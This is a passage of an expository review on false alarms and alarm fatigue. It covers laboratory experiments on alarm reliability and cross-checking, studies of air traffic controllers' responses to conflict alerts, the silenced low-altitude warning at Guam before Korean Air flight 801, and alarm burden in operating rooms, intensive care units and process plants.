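Checking had a price. The groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed an average of about 61 orders per block, against about 75 in the experiment without cross-checks. Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checking of alarms with very low PPVs "over-checking". The scoring rules allow a rough estimate of whether it paid:

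- At a PPV of 0.1, a block of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, four of them true. Ignoring them all would have made about 90% of the decisions right. Cross-checking made 98% right, or about three more decisions per block. Each was worth four points (two gained instead of two lost), so checking earned about 13 points. The 14 lost orders cost 21.
- At a PPV of 0.3, there were about 47 alarms, and checking raised the share of correct decisions from about 70% to 95%. That is 12 more correct decisions, worth nearly 50 points, against the same cost of about 21.

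By this estimate, people over-checked at 0.1 but not at 0.3. The estimate uses the average loss of orders across three groups and compares different people, so it can't settle a close case like 0.1.

Participants treated the two kinds of error differently, although the points gave them no reason to. An alarm with a PPV of 0.9 leaves the same uncertainty as one with a PPV of 0.1, because the better guess is right nine times out of ten in both cases. Participants usually accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container, but they checked nearly every alarm to avoid a 10% risk of letting a faulty one through.

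Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations for the bias. The chemical plant scenario may have made misses seem more serious than the scoring made them. Or people may find it more acceptable to make a mistake by following a machine's advice than by ignoring it. If the second explanation is right, the bias should also appear with other decision aids, such as car navigation systems, but the researchers say this needs more study.

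### More laborious checks and a heavier workload

In the next experiment, 60 participants had to check both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds instead of eight. They cross-checked somewhat less than the participants in the previous experiment, but the overall pattern stayed the same, and cross-checking remained the most common response at every PPV except 0.9. Only three participants ignored more than 80% of their alarms.

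Few participants gave up the check, which is a little surprising because a check that takes nearly twice as long should be worth making less often. The longer check seems to have hurt their performance on the other task very little, which may be why they kept making it. They completed about 59 orders on average, as many as people had completed in the first block of the previous experiment.

Adding work had a clearer effect. In the last experiment, another 60 students did the ordering and alarm tasks along with a third task, replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. Ignoring returned at the lowest PPV, 0.1, where participants ignored most of their alarms and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, participants mostly responded directly, whereas those with less work had mostly cross-checked. Cross-checking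 was the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

The extra work did not change the alarm's PPV at any level, so distrust alone cannot explain why people now ignored more alarms at 0.1. Overload alone cannot explain it either, because participants gave up checking mainly where a guess was likely to be right. They ignored the alarms that were nearly always false and obeyed those that were usually true. Manzey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bliss and Dunn (2000), who also found that a heavier workload strengthens the cry-wolf effect.

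Workload and low PPV can therefore combine, because a low PPV gives people a reason to doubt an alert and a heavy workload leaves them without time to check it. The remaining cause of a missed response, failure to recognise the danger, played no part here because the red light had only one meaning and the experimenters had explained it.

### Is it rational to ignore alerts?

The experiments suggest that people who ignore alerts may simply be making a good decision. The argument has three premises:

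1. The supervisor knows roughly what share of the alerts is true.
2. The supervisor weighs the cost of responding to a false alert against the cost of ignoring a true one.
3. The supervisor has no way to check whether a particular alert is true.

If all three hold, every alert looks the same, so the best response to one is the best response to all. Let C be the loss from responding to a false alert and M the loss from ignoring a true one. Responding is better when PPV × M is greater than (1 − PPV) × C, or equivalently when the PPV is above C / (C + M). Below that value, the supervisor should ignore every alert. The argument therefore predicts extreme responding, not probability matching.

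Participants in the laboratory had a fairly good idea of the alarms' positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct. Wiczorek and Manzey found a correlation of 0.65 between the PPV that participants estimated and the share of alarms they responded to. Trust predicted responses less well, with a correlation of 0.35, and a statistical test found no sign that the estimated PPV affected responses through trust. Ratings of trust in the alarms were lowest at a PPV of 0.5, not at 0.1. Wiczorek and Manzey think the ratings mainly reflected how predictable the alarms were, since alarms that are nearly always wrong are quite predictable. Some of what looks like learned distrust may therefore be a calm expectation that the next alarm will be false. However, Wiczorek and Manzey measured trust on a single scale, and they note that a measure with several dimensions might give a different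 result.

These participants had practice feedback and the true figures, which working supervisors rarely get. Supervisors generally have to judge from experience, which is difficult when failures are rare. The chance that 20 alerts in a row will all be false is about 40% if the PPV is 4.5%, as in the worked example with one failure in 1,000 cases, and about 90% if the PPV is 0.5%. Someone who has seen only 20 false alerts cannot reliably tell which of these alarms they have, although the difference could matter a great deal.

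The evidence is mixed on how well people weigh the consequences of errors. Getty and colleagues found nearly optimal behaviour under their payoffs. In the experiment without cross-checks, both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so the critical PPV was 0.5 and everyone with a PPV of 0.1 or 0.3 should have ignored all alarms. Of those 23 people, 12 ignored almost all of them, nine mixed their responses and two responded to nearly everything. At a PPV of 0.5, mixing responses doesn't lower the expected alarm score, because every strategy is right half the time.

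Meyer's *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) is also evidence against a purely rational account. Participants partly adjusted to the warnings' validity, but they kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment, especially when the warning was integrated into the display they were judging.

In the experiment without cross-checks, participants could not learn about the alarm by responding to it, because they got no feedback on individual decisions after the practice block. With feedback, mixed responses could be a defensible way to monitor an unreliable alarm, since a supervisor who answers an occasional alert may notice that the alarm has improved or that failures have become more common. Participants also gained nothing by responding occasionally in the hope of catching a few real faults, because each response was more likely to be wrong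 than right.

A more serious problem is that the experimenters decided how bad a missed failure was relative to a false alert. If missing a failure is 99 times as bad as responding to a false alert, the critical PPV falls from 50% to 1%, and it is best to respond every time to an alert with a PPV of 4.5%. Manzey and colleagues accept this, writing that ignoring alarms can be a rational choice, but not with respect to safety. Ignoring them may still be rational for an individual supervisor, who spends time and effort on each false alert and may never see the rare failure that worries the organisation.

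Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend clear and binding orders to respond to every alarm when misses are far worse than false alarms and cross-checking is impossible. Commercial pilots already have such instructions for warnings of a possible collision with other traffic. When more than half of the alarms are true, they would automate the response instead, since people tend to respond to all of them anyway. Automation works for a faulty container but is less useful for many low-confidence alerts, which are issued because the machine may not be able to cope without a person.

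**Having no way to check.** The argument that it is rational to ignore alerts assumes that people cannot check them, so it applies best to supervisors who have no other data or no time to look at it. In the experiments with cross-checks, once participants could find out in eight seconds whether an alarm was true, nearly all of them stopped ignoring alarms, even at a PPV of 0.1. Bliss found a similar pattern in a 2003 review of his own experiments, which Manzey and colleagues summarise. At PPVs from 0.5 to 0.75, at most 12% of participants used an extreme strategy when they could check the alarms, and up to 52% did when they could not.

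### The limits of short experiments

Manzey and colleagues ran the experiments with and without cross-checks one after another, using different students, instead of assigning participants to them at random. They also raised the maximum bonus from €8 to €15 when they introduced the checks. The change in behaviour was so large that the bonus is unlikely to account for it, but smaller differences between experiments, such as the slight fall in checking when it became more laborious, are less certain. The evidence for the effects of PPV is stronger, because the experimenters randomly assigned participants to its five levels.

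The cross-check was also more reliable than most real ones because it always gave the right answer. A supervisor who looks at a second instrument may find it ambiguous or affected by the same fault. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people use it instead of ignoring the alarm. A direct response took only one or two clicks to send the container back, which may partly explain participants' willingness to respond when the PPV was high.

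All participants in the four experiments were students, and the sessions were short, with one or two main blocks of 100 containers after practice. Someone who finds most alarms false for half an hour may still check them conscientiously, but the experiments cannot show whether the same person would do so after five years with a colleague who never checks. They also used a single alarm, so they did not test the fatigue that comes from many alarms sounding at once.

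The lowest failure rate in these experiments was one container in 20. At that rate, a participant encountered about five faulty containers per block and had a reason to keep looking. At one failure in 1,000, the participant would probably have finished the session without encountering any.

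## False alerts in air traffic control and the cockpit

Air traffic controllers may work for years with alerts that are often wrong, so they show more about professional practice than students in a short experiment do. Their main alert, the conflict alert, appears on the radar display when two aircraft seem about to come closer than the rules allow. It is a hazard alarm because it concerns the aircraft, not the program that tracks them.

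Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain that the program projects each aircraft's path a set time ahead and gives an alert if the distance between two projected positions falls below the required minimum. Suppose two aircraft are flying towards the same point from opposite directions, and one is due to turn left in 12 seconds. The program doesn't account for the planned turn, so it gives an unnecessary alert. As with collision warnings in cars, projecting less far ahead would reduce such alerts but leave less time to act.

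### Five control centres

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in recordings of real traffic at US en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports. They classified 495 conflict alerts as true or false and checked how the controllers had responded. About 45% of the alerts were false, with a range of 28% to 58% across the centres, so the positive predictive value (PPV) ranged from 0.42 to 0.72.

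Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true alerts or answered them later, as would be expected if false alerts had taught them to distrust the system. Controllers at these centres left more alerts unanswered, but nothing indicated that the unanswered alerts were true. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different figures of 497 alerts, 47% of them false. It also reports that aircraft came too close to each other no more often at centres with more false alerts.

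The overall share of alerts that go unanswered is a poor measure of the cry-wolf effect, because it rises with the share of false alerts even when controllers' behaviour stays the same. Suppose the controllers at every centre respond to 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. At a centre where 28% of alerts are false, 27% of all alerts get no response. At a centre where 58% are false, 45% get no response. A researcher who didn't separate true alerts from false ones would wrongly report a strong cry-wolf effect.

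The study included only about 270 true alerts, so it could still have failed to detect a slight rise in missed ones. The five centres presumably differed in their traffic and airspace as well as in their false alerts. To decide which alerts were true, the researchers also had to estimate where the aircraft would have gone if nobody had intervened.

### Why the controllers kept responding

The finding fits the laboratory results better than it first appears to, because even the centre with the most false alerts had a PPV above the range in which responses slowed in the experiment by Getty and colleagues. The controllers' experience is weak evidence about alerts with a PPV of 5%, which is often the level when failures are rare.

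Controllers can also check an alert against the radar display, which shows each aircraft's position and altitude. The students in the chemical plant experiments rarely ignored alarms that they could check, and controllers have the further advantage of watching the traffic before an alert. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came, so they did not need to trust the alert to act.

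When conflicts were harder to visualise, controllers showed more reliance, holding back when the system gave no alert, and less compliance, acting less often when it gave one. These are the conflicts in which an alert could add most to what the controller already knows. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the FAA did not need to change the alert program substantially, but might modify it for these cases.

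### Alerts that told controllers nothing new

The FAA requested a study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006, in which the controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly answered an alert. The team examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which alert controllers when an aircraft is too low or soon will be. They compared computer records with voice recordings and counted any relevant message to a pilot or another controller as a response.

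| | Conflict alerts, en route | Conflict alerts, near airports | Low-altitude warnings, en route | Low-altitude warnings, near airports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts examined | 231 | 376 | 46 | 132 |
| No response from the controller | 62% | 44% | 91% | 61% |
| Gave no useful information (upper estimate) | 87% | 81% | 97% | 87% |

The upper estimates in the last row also count alerts that controllers had anticipated. Of the aircraft in conflict alerts that got a response, 67% got it before the alert. Controllers responded in 38% of en route conflict alerts, so about two-thirds of those, or 25% of the total, came too late to tell the controller anything new. Adding the 62% that got no response gives 87%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), a shorter paper by the same team, uses only the lower figures and describes 62% of en route conflict alerts as unnecessary.

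Many alerts were also too brief to be useful. The team estimated that it takes at least 20 seconds for a controller to notice an alert and speak to the pilot and for the aircraft to respond. But 31% of en route conflict alerts lasted no more than one 12-second radar update, and 36% of those near airports ended within about 15 seconds. Either the controller had already acted or the danger had passed by itself. Other alerts involved aircraft that were deliberately flying close together. About half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts belonged to special categories, such as military and training flights, whose movements controllers often arrange in advance.

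When controllers' first response came after a conflict alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a traffic advisory, which tells the pilot about the other aircraft, and 88 seconds for an instruction to change course, height or speed. Allendoerfer and colleagues think controllers were waiting to see how the situation developed, which is reasonable when most conflicts resolve themselves. A laboratory researcher might interpret similar delays as a cry-wolf effect.

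None of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings in Allendoerfer and colleagues' larger sample led to an operational error, in which a controller lets aircraft lose the required separation. The researchers therefore treated alerts without a response as nuisance alarms. This assumption is generous, because a controller who missed a dangerous alert and was lucky would count the same as one who looked and correctly decided to do nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they could not know what a controller knew at the time.

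They nevertheless warn that so many nuisance alarms desensitise controllers and make them more likely to overlook real danger. They base this warning on research in other settings, including hospitals, and did not measure the effect themselves. The NTSB had listed 11 accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice an alert or did not act on it properly. These cases show that missed alerts can be deadly, but they provide little evidence about the cause, because accident investigations leave out the many alerts that controllers answered in time.

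The two studies are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Wickens commented on the data analysis in the FAA report, and both teams found that controllers acted before the alerts. Their figures differ partly because Wickens and colleagues counted false alerts, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues also counted true alerts that came after the controller had acted. Wickens and colleagues saw little need for change because controllers still answered true alerts, but Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alarms a top priority, because each one interrupts a controller's work even if it does not damage trust. They suggested, for instance, a snooze function that would silence an alert until the situation met some further condition.

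### An alert that was almost always false

Diack, Blundell and Li later studied a much less credible alert in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*. They examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts that a control system in West African upper airspace produced between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 (99.4%) to be false, although the paper gives 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in another. The PPV was about 0.6%.

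The main cause was a fault in the system, which located aircraft both by radar, updated every 5 to 12 seconds, and by a signal that each aircraft broadcast every second. When the two positions did not line up, the display showed one aircraft as two, and the program gave an alert because they appeared too close together. This happened 229 times. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft, only two false positions near each other. The other 55 false alerts concerned pairs of aircraft that were far enough apart. The researchers blame many of these on controllers' habit of closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace.

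Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the alerts reduced their situation awareness (their grasp of where the aircraft were and what would happen next). Three reported no effect. Asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed the alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply inhibited it (switched it off).

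The controllers gave yes-or-no answers about themselves, and nobody tested their awareness. Their answers about behaviour are more informative. Most said they kept checking an alert that was almost never true, much like the students who could check their alarms at a PPV of 0.1, but about a quarter said they did not. Diack and colleagues attribute this to the high frequency of the alerts, yet 315 alerts in 11 months is about one a day for the whole airspace. Learned distrust seems a better explanation than overload, at least if other alarms in the control room added little to the burden.

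No incident resulted from any of the alerts, but this is weak evidence that the controllers would have caught a real conflict, because only two of the alerts were true. Diack and colleagues suggest that controllers avoided trouble by anticipating it with the help of another, more accurate tool that predicts further ahead. If so, the controllers had learned to work without the short-term alert, their last line of defence.

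### The silenced warning at Guam

Controllers can ignore an alert, but an organisation can also remove it. Allendoerfer and colleagues recount a 1990s accident investigation which found that someone at an FAA facility had muted the loudspeaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. At Guam, the FAA used software to suppress low-altitude warnings.

Guam's low-altitude warning system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the airport radar. From February 1995, new software blocked all alerts within 54 nautical miles, leaving only a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early and hit a hill about three miles short of the airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died.

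According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. The report lists the blocked warning as a contributing factor. FAA representatives told investigators that the warning was blocked temporarily to reduce nuisance warnings, but the agency could not document its specific reasons. An FAA web page on the accident, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes the change to "reliability concerns". The only evidence of the motive is what officials said afterwards, so it is impossible to tell whether controllers distrusted the warnings, were overloaded by them, or were merely annoyed.

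The evidence about what the warning would have done is stronger. Investigators and FAA staff simulated the system with its original settings and found that it would have given the approach controller a visual and audible alert 64 seconds before the crash. By then the aircraft had switched to the airport tower's radio frequency, so the approach controller would have had to call the tower, which would then have had to warn the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time.

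That conclusion assumes the controller acts on the alert at once. The few comparable cases in the FAA study support this assumption. Controllers who contacted a colleague after a low-altitude warning did so within a median of 4.5 seconds, but there were only five such responses. The controller at Guam, however, had stopped monitoring the flight, and he did not notice a visual warning that a second radar display in front of him showed from six seconds before the crash until at least 23 seconds after it. If the FAA had left the original system running with its nuisance warnings, he might also have discounted the valid one. The accident shows the danger of removing an alert, but it does not show how people respond to one that often sounds for nothing.

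The FAA restored the full warning 17 days after the accident, after adjusting its settings to produce fewer false alerts. The quick repair suggests that the FAA could have adjusted the settings earlier instead of blocking the warning. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, blocking the warning had spared them some 16,000 nuisance alarms in two and a half years, but it also removed an alert that might have saved 228 people. Some of the other blocked warnings might have been useful too. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which reports an experiment with a cockpit traffic display, likewise concludes that extra false alarms can be justified because systems prone to misses harm performance.

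The risk had already appeared in 1989, when a USAir jet approaching Kansas City struck four transmission cables. The low-altitude warning did not sound because the aircraft was in an area where the FAA had blocked it to reduce false alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible and accepted the FAA's response in January 1994, the same month that the FAA delivered the modified software to Guam. FAA inspectors noted the blocked warning at Guam in 1995, but only as an item of information, and their 1997 report did not mention it. After the Guam accident, the FAA reported that another low-altitude warning, at Aspen in the Colorado mountains, was out of service because of its many false alerts.

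These cases all concern decisions by an organisation, but an older accident comes closer to the cry-wolf effect in an individual. In 1972, before low-altitude warnings existed, a controller near Miami saw on his display that Eastern Air Lines flight 401 was at only 900 feet. He asked the crew how things were going and got a reassuring answer. He also knew that the equipment sometimes showed wrong figures for up to three sweeps of the radar. According to the NTSB, the crew's answer and this knowledge together led him to believe that the flight, which then crashed, was in no immediate danger. He had good reason to distrust the display, but the crew's answer may have mattered just as much, and we can't separate the two influences.

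### A true warning flag in the cockpit

Flight 801 also involved an actual low-confidence alert. The glideslope, a radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway on a normal approach, was out of service at Guam for reconstruction. When a cockpit instrument receives no valid glideslope signal, an "off" flag covers the needle to warn pilots not to rely on it.

The captain knew about the outage and mentioned it in his briefing, about half an hour before the crash. Yet when the flight engineer asked during the approach whether the glideslope was working, the captain answered yes. The first officer replied that it was "not useable". Less than a minute before impact, the captain asked whether it was working. The NTSB concluded that the crew had enough information to ignore the glideslope, including the flags, which should have been visible for at least part of the approach.

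Investigators had to reconstruct what the instruments had shown. Later tests by Korean Air and the Korean aviation authority found that stray radio signals could move the needle and that a steady signal could make the flag disappear. But the testers had used extreme signals close to the antenna of an aircraft on the ground, and the NTSB thought such a signal was unlikely to have lasted for minutes in flight.

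If the flag was there, false alarms are an unlikely reason for the captain to have disregarded it, because he had been told separately that it was true. He seems not to have recognised what it meant for the approach he was flying. Fatigue may have played a part, since the NTSB listed it as a contributing factor and the captain said during the flight that he was sleepy.

About ten hours earlier, the crew of a Boeing 727 had made the same approach to Guam and seen the opposite fault. Their instruments showed a centred glideslope with no warning flag, although the beam was switched off. The NTSB's review of the maintenance records suggested that a newly installed satellite navigation unit was the cause. The missing flag did no harm because the crew did not rely on it. They already knew that the glideslope was out of service and, in the first officer's words, "never thought twice" about the reading.

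## Alarm fatigue in anaesthesia, intensive care and process control

An anaesthetist in heart surgery can get as many alarms in 15 minutes as the repaired low-altitude warning system at Guam gave controllers in a day. At that rate, the anaesthetist can leave even a trusted alarm unanswered because there are too many others.

It is hard to show that load is the cause, partly because of how hospitals define alarm fatigue. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) cites the international standard for medical alarm systems, which describes alarm fatigue as desensitisation that has several causes and is associated with a delayed, inadequate or absent response. Under that definition, a nurse who ignores an alarm because it is usually wrong has alarm fatigue, and so does a nurse who misses it because three others are sounding.

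To isolate the effect of alarm load, a study would have to change the number of alarms while keeping the share of true ones constant. Suppose one ward has 100 alarms a shift, 10 of them true, and another has 200, 20 of them true. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 10% on both wards, so learned distrust should be about the same, and slower responses on the second ward would point to overload. In real hospitals, nearly all the extra alarms are unneeded, so the PPV falls as the load rises. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that there is still no good evidence of how strongly alarm load is related to alarm fatigue, and no agreement on how to measure the fatigue.

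### Alarms during operations

Watson, Russell and Sanderson (2000), in *Ecological Interface Design for Anaesthesia Monitoring*, observed 42 operations at the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Alarms sounded 1,358 times, and anaesthetists actively adjusted the patient's state in response to 46 of the sounds, or 3.4%. Nearly two-thirds of the sounds only repeated an alarm that had already gone off. Even without the repeats, few alarms led to action. Anaesthetists responded to 16% of the alarms while putting patients to sleep and 12.5% during the main part of the operation, but to only one of 124 as patients woke up. (These responses add up to 50, not 46, so the finer figures are approximate.)

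The anaesthetists' comments suggest that they usually knew why an alarm was sounding. One expected the high-blood-pressure alarm to sound again because the drugs needed a little time to work, and the pressure was already falling. Another said the heart monitor gave a noise alarm every time the surgeon used diathermy, an electrical cutting tool. Alarms for disconnected sensors were common as patients woke up, when the anaesthetist's hands were full, "so you have to ignore them".

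Only the last comment is mainly about load. The anaesthetist waiting for a drug to work was in much the same position as an air traffic controller who has already turned an aircraft when the conflict alert comes. Seagull and Sanderson (2001), in *Anesthesia alarms in context*, allowed for this by sorting alarms into those that required a corrective response, those that were the intended result of a decision, nuisances that the anaesthetist ignored, and reminders. Across four types of surgery, they found that the number and rate of alarms depended strongly on the type and phase of the operation, and that responses to the same alarm differed between phases. A single response rate for anaesthesia therefore averages over very different situations.

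Heart surgery produces far more alarms. Schmid, Göpfert and colleagues (2011), in *The wolf is crying in the operating room*, filmed the anaesthetist's workplace during 25 heart operations and counted 8,975 alarms, an average of 359 per operation or 1.2 a minute. About 80% had no therapeutic consequences. By contrast, de Man, Greuters and Boer (2013), in *Intra-operative monitoring*, found one alarm every 2.9 minutes. Schmid's team used the same fixed alarm settings for all patients, which may have increased the count because nobody could adjust the limits for a patient whose normal blood pressure was unusual.

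An earlier conference report by the same team, *Patient monitor and ventilation workstation alarming patterns during cardiac surgery* (2009), found that doctors visibly reacted to only half of the roughly 3,500 alarms that reviewers judged both valid and relevant. These came from a slightly different total of 9,460 alarms, about a third of which the team had set aside as technical or static. Doctors may have missed some of the other half. Others may have concerned a problem that the anaesthetist was already treating, since a patient whose blood pressure stays low for ten minutes can set off many relevant alarms but may need only one decision.

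### Alarms about the patient and alarms about the monitor

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days and reported the results in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*. Monitors on 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. A nurse looking after two such beds would hear one about every four minutes throughout a 12-hour shift, not counting alarms from other beds.

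Nearly a third of all the alarms, 791,632, were technical. These are low-confidence alerts, which indicate that an electrode has come loose, a sensor has failed or a signal is too noisy. When the heart signal becomes noisy, the monitor first displays a silent "Artifact" message and keeps checking for dangerous heart rhythms. If the noise persists, it stops checking, which leaves the patient without any rhythm alarms, and sounds an "Arrhythmia Suspend" alarm, a continuous tone like a foghorn. But this is one of many technical alarms, and the hospital could not change the settings of any of them.

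Four nurse researchers also checked 12,671 of the heart-rhythm alarms against other recorded signals. An alarm for a stopped heart, for instance, should coincide with a drop in arterial pressure to near zero. They judged 88.8% of the alarms to be false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

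Some of the alarm burden came from the hospital's own choices. It had lowered the upper heart-rate limit from the manufacturer's 150 beats a minute to 130 and added sounds to several rhythm alarms that the manufacturer had left as silent messages, though it had also made a few others less insistent. The stricter settings extended the manufacturer's fail-safe approach.

Drew and colleagues measured the alarm load on staff, not how staff responded to it. To illustrate the consequences, they cite a 2010 death in which monitors gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal inspectors took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. The case fits overload better than distrust, because someone who distrusts an alarm has usually noticed it. However, the only evidence is what staff recalled after the death.

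### Earlier alarms and slower nurses

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) made the best-known attempt to measure nurses' response to alarms on hospital wards, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients in a children's hospital for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. An alarm counted as actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By this standard, 87.1% of alarms about patients' condition in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were nonactionable.

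The researchers measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window or door after each alarm that might have been serious and came when no clinician was in the room. They also counted the nonactionable alarms from the same patient's equipment over the previous 120 minutes, updating the count every minute. They excluded the first two hours of each session because the count was still incomplete, which left 647 alarms.

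| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous 120 minutes | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
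| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response was ten times slower in the highest group than in the lowest. On the ward, the median hardly changed and was shortest in the highest group, but the slowest responses became much slower. In a statistical model of the response times, the lowest group differed significantly from each of the other two in both units, while the two higher groups did not differ significantly from each other in either.

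Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain these results, but do not claim to have shown this. They had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A nurse busy with another child will answer late however many alarms there have been.

The cause could also run the other way. A loose sensor goes on giving alarms until somebody fixes it. If a nurse is held up elsewhere, the nonactionable alarms from that patient pile up, and the next alarm waits as long as the previous ones did. The slow response would then have produced the high alarm count. (Bonafide and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, but their measure cannot exclude it.)

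Even if the earlier alarms did slow the nurses down, the study could not show whether the cause was overload or distrust. Since 99% of the ward alarms were nonactionable, the number of nonactionable alarms was nearly the same as the total number of alarms. A nurse who had received 80 of them had a heavier workload and also more reason to expect the next one to be unneeded. The measure left out alarms from the nurse's other patients, which add to the workload but give no information about this patient's sensor. If those alarms also slowed nurses down, that would be better evidence of overload.

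A larger study at the same hospital modelled several factors at once. It covered 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours in one unit, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. HealthDay's *Nurse, What's Taking So Long?* reports that nurses took 10.4 minutes or longer to respond to half of the alarms, but reached the 50 critical ones in about a minute on average. Nurses with a single patient responded faster than those with more, and HealthDay adds that responses slowed a little with every hour of the shift. The median response time was six minutes when the patient's family was absent and 12 when they were present, presumably because a parent at the bedside would call for help.

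These results don't look much like desensitisation. Bonafide's explanation is that the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter, and none of the 100 patients came to harm from a delay. The effect of having several patients does suggest overload, but from caring for the patients as well as from their alarms. Fifty critical alarms are too few to rule out a rare disaster. If nurses badly missed one critical alarm in 100, a sample of 50 would contain no such miss about 60% of the time.

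### Studies that tried to improve the response

Alarm burden is likely to grow as hospitals extend continuous monitoring to ordinary wards. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covered 67 studies from 19 countries. Wearable sensors consistently helped staff notice deterioration earlier, but the effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed. One possible reason is that staff are too busy to use the earlier alerts. Of the 48 studies on alerting, 30 reported mainly negative effects. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, as is usual in a scoping review, so this count shows how common the complaint is but not how large the effect is.

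The obvious test of alarm fatigue is to cut the number of alarms and see whether people respond better to the rest, and recent studies have done parts of this. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, studied two Israeli intensive care units that let nurses set alarm limits, which had been the doctors' job. Student observers recorded whether staff reacted at all, even by raising their heads. The share of alarms that got a reaction rose from 65% to 69% in the children's unit and stayed at 50% in the adult unit.

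The four-point difference could easily be due to chance, as the observers recorded only 435 alarm events before the change and 288 after it across both units. Most nurses felt more confident in setting limits. But the study had no control group and was not designed to test whether the number of alarms fell, so it provides little evidence about alarm load.

Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, studied 115 intensive care nurses and included a control group. A reminder tool was given to 62 of the nurses in addition to an existing set of alarm-management practices, and response times fell by roughly 15% to 23% in that group only. The researchers did not assign nurses at random, and a reminder works on attention, so faster responses do not show that there had been too many alarms.

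*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a 2021 study, compared alarms and nurses' responses before and after training. The share of alarms that were false fell from 79.5% of 694 to 48.9% of 522. The share that nurses dealt with effectively, by finding the cause and acting on it or telling a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

This rise may not reflect a recovery from alarm fatigue, because the overall share of alarms dealt with effectively also depends on how many alarms are true, as with the unanswered conflict alerts in air traffic control. If nurses had dealt effectively with 60% of true alarms and 33.5% of false ones both before and after the training, the overall share would still have risen from about 39% to about 47%, as observed.

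*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (2026), a review of nine studies, found that measures to improve alarm management were mostly associated with fewer alarms and less reported fatigue, but that researchers rarely examined patient outcomes. There is therefore much stronger evidence that hospitals can reduce alarms than that staff then respond faster to the alarms that matter.

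### Alarm floods

Overload is easier to separate from distrust when every alarm is true. That can happen in an alarm flood, a burst of alarms too large for people to handle one by one, which often comes from a single disturbance. Suppose a pump in a chemical plant stops. The flow behind it drops, setting off a low-flow alarm. The tank that feeds it fills up, setting off a high-level alarm. The reactor that depended on the flow overheats, then its pressure rises, and automatic valves open, adding more messages. All of these alarms are correct, so the operator has no reason to distrust them, but the one fact the operator needs, that the pump has stopped, is now one line in a long list.

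Herdt and colleagues list tightly coupled equipment as a common cause of nuisance alarms, along with small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety. Process plants are particularly prone to alarm floods because their parts are physically connected. The parts of a human body are also connected, and anaesthetists can face something similar. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2019) treats floods separately from the cry-wolf effect and notes that some of the alarms in a flood may come from a different patient care area.

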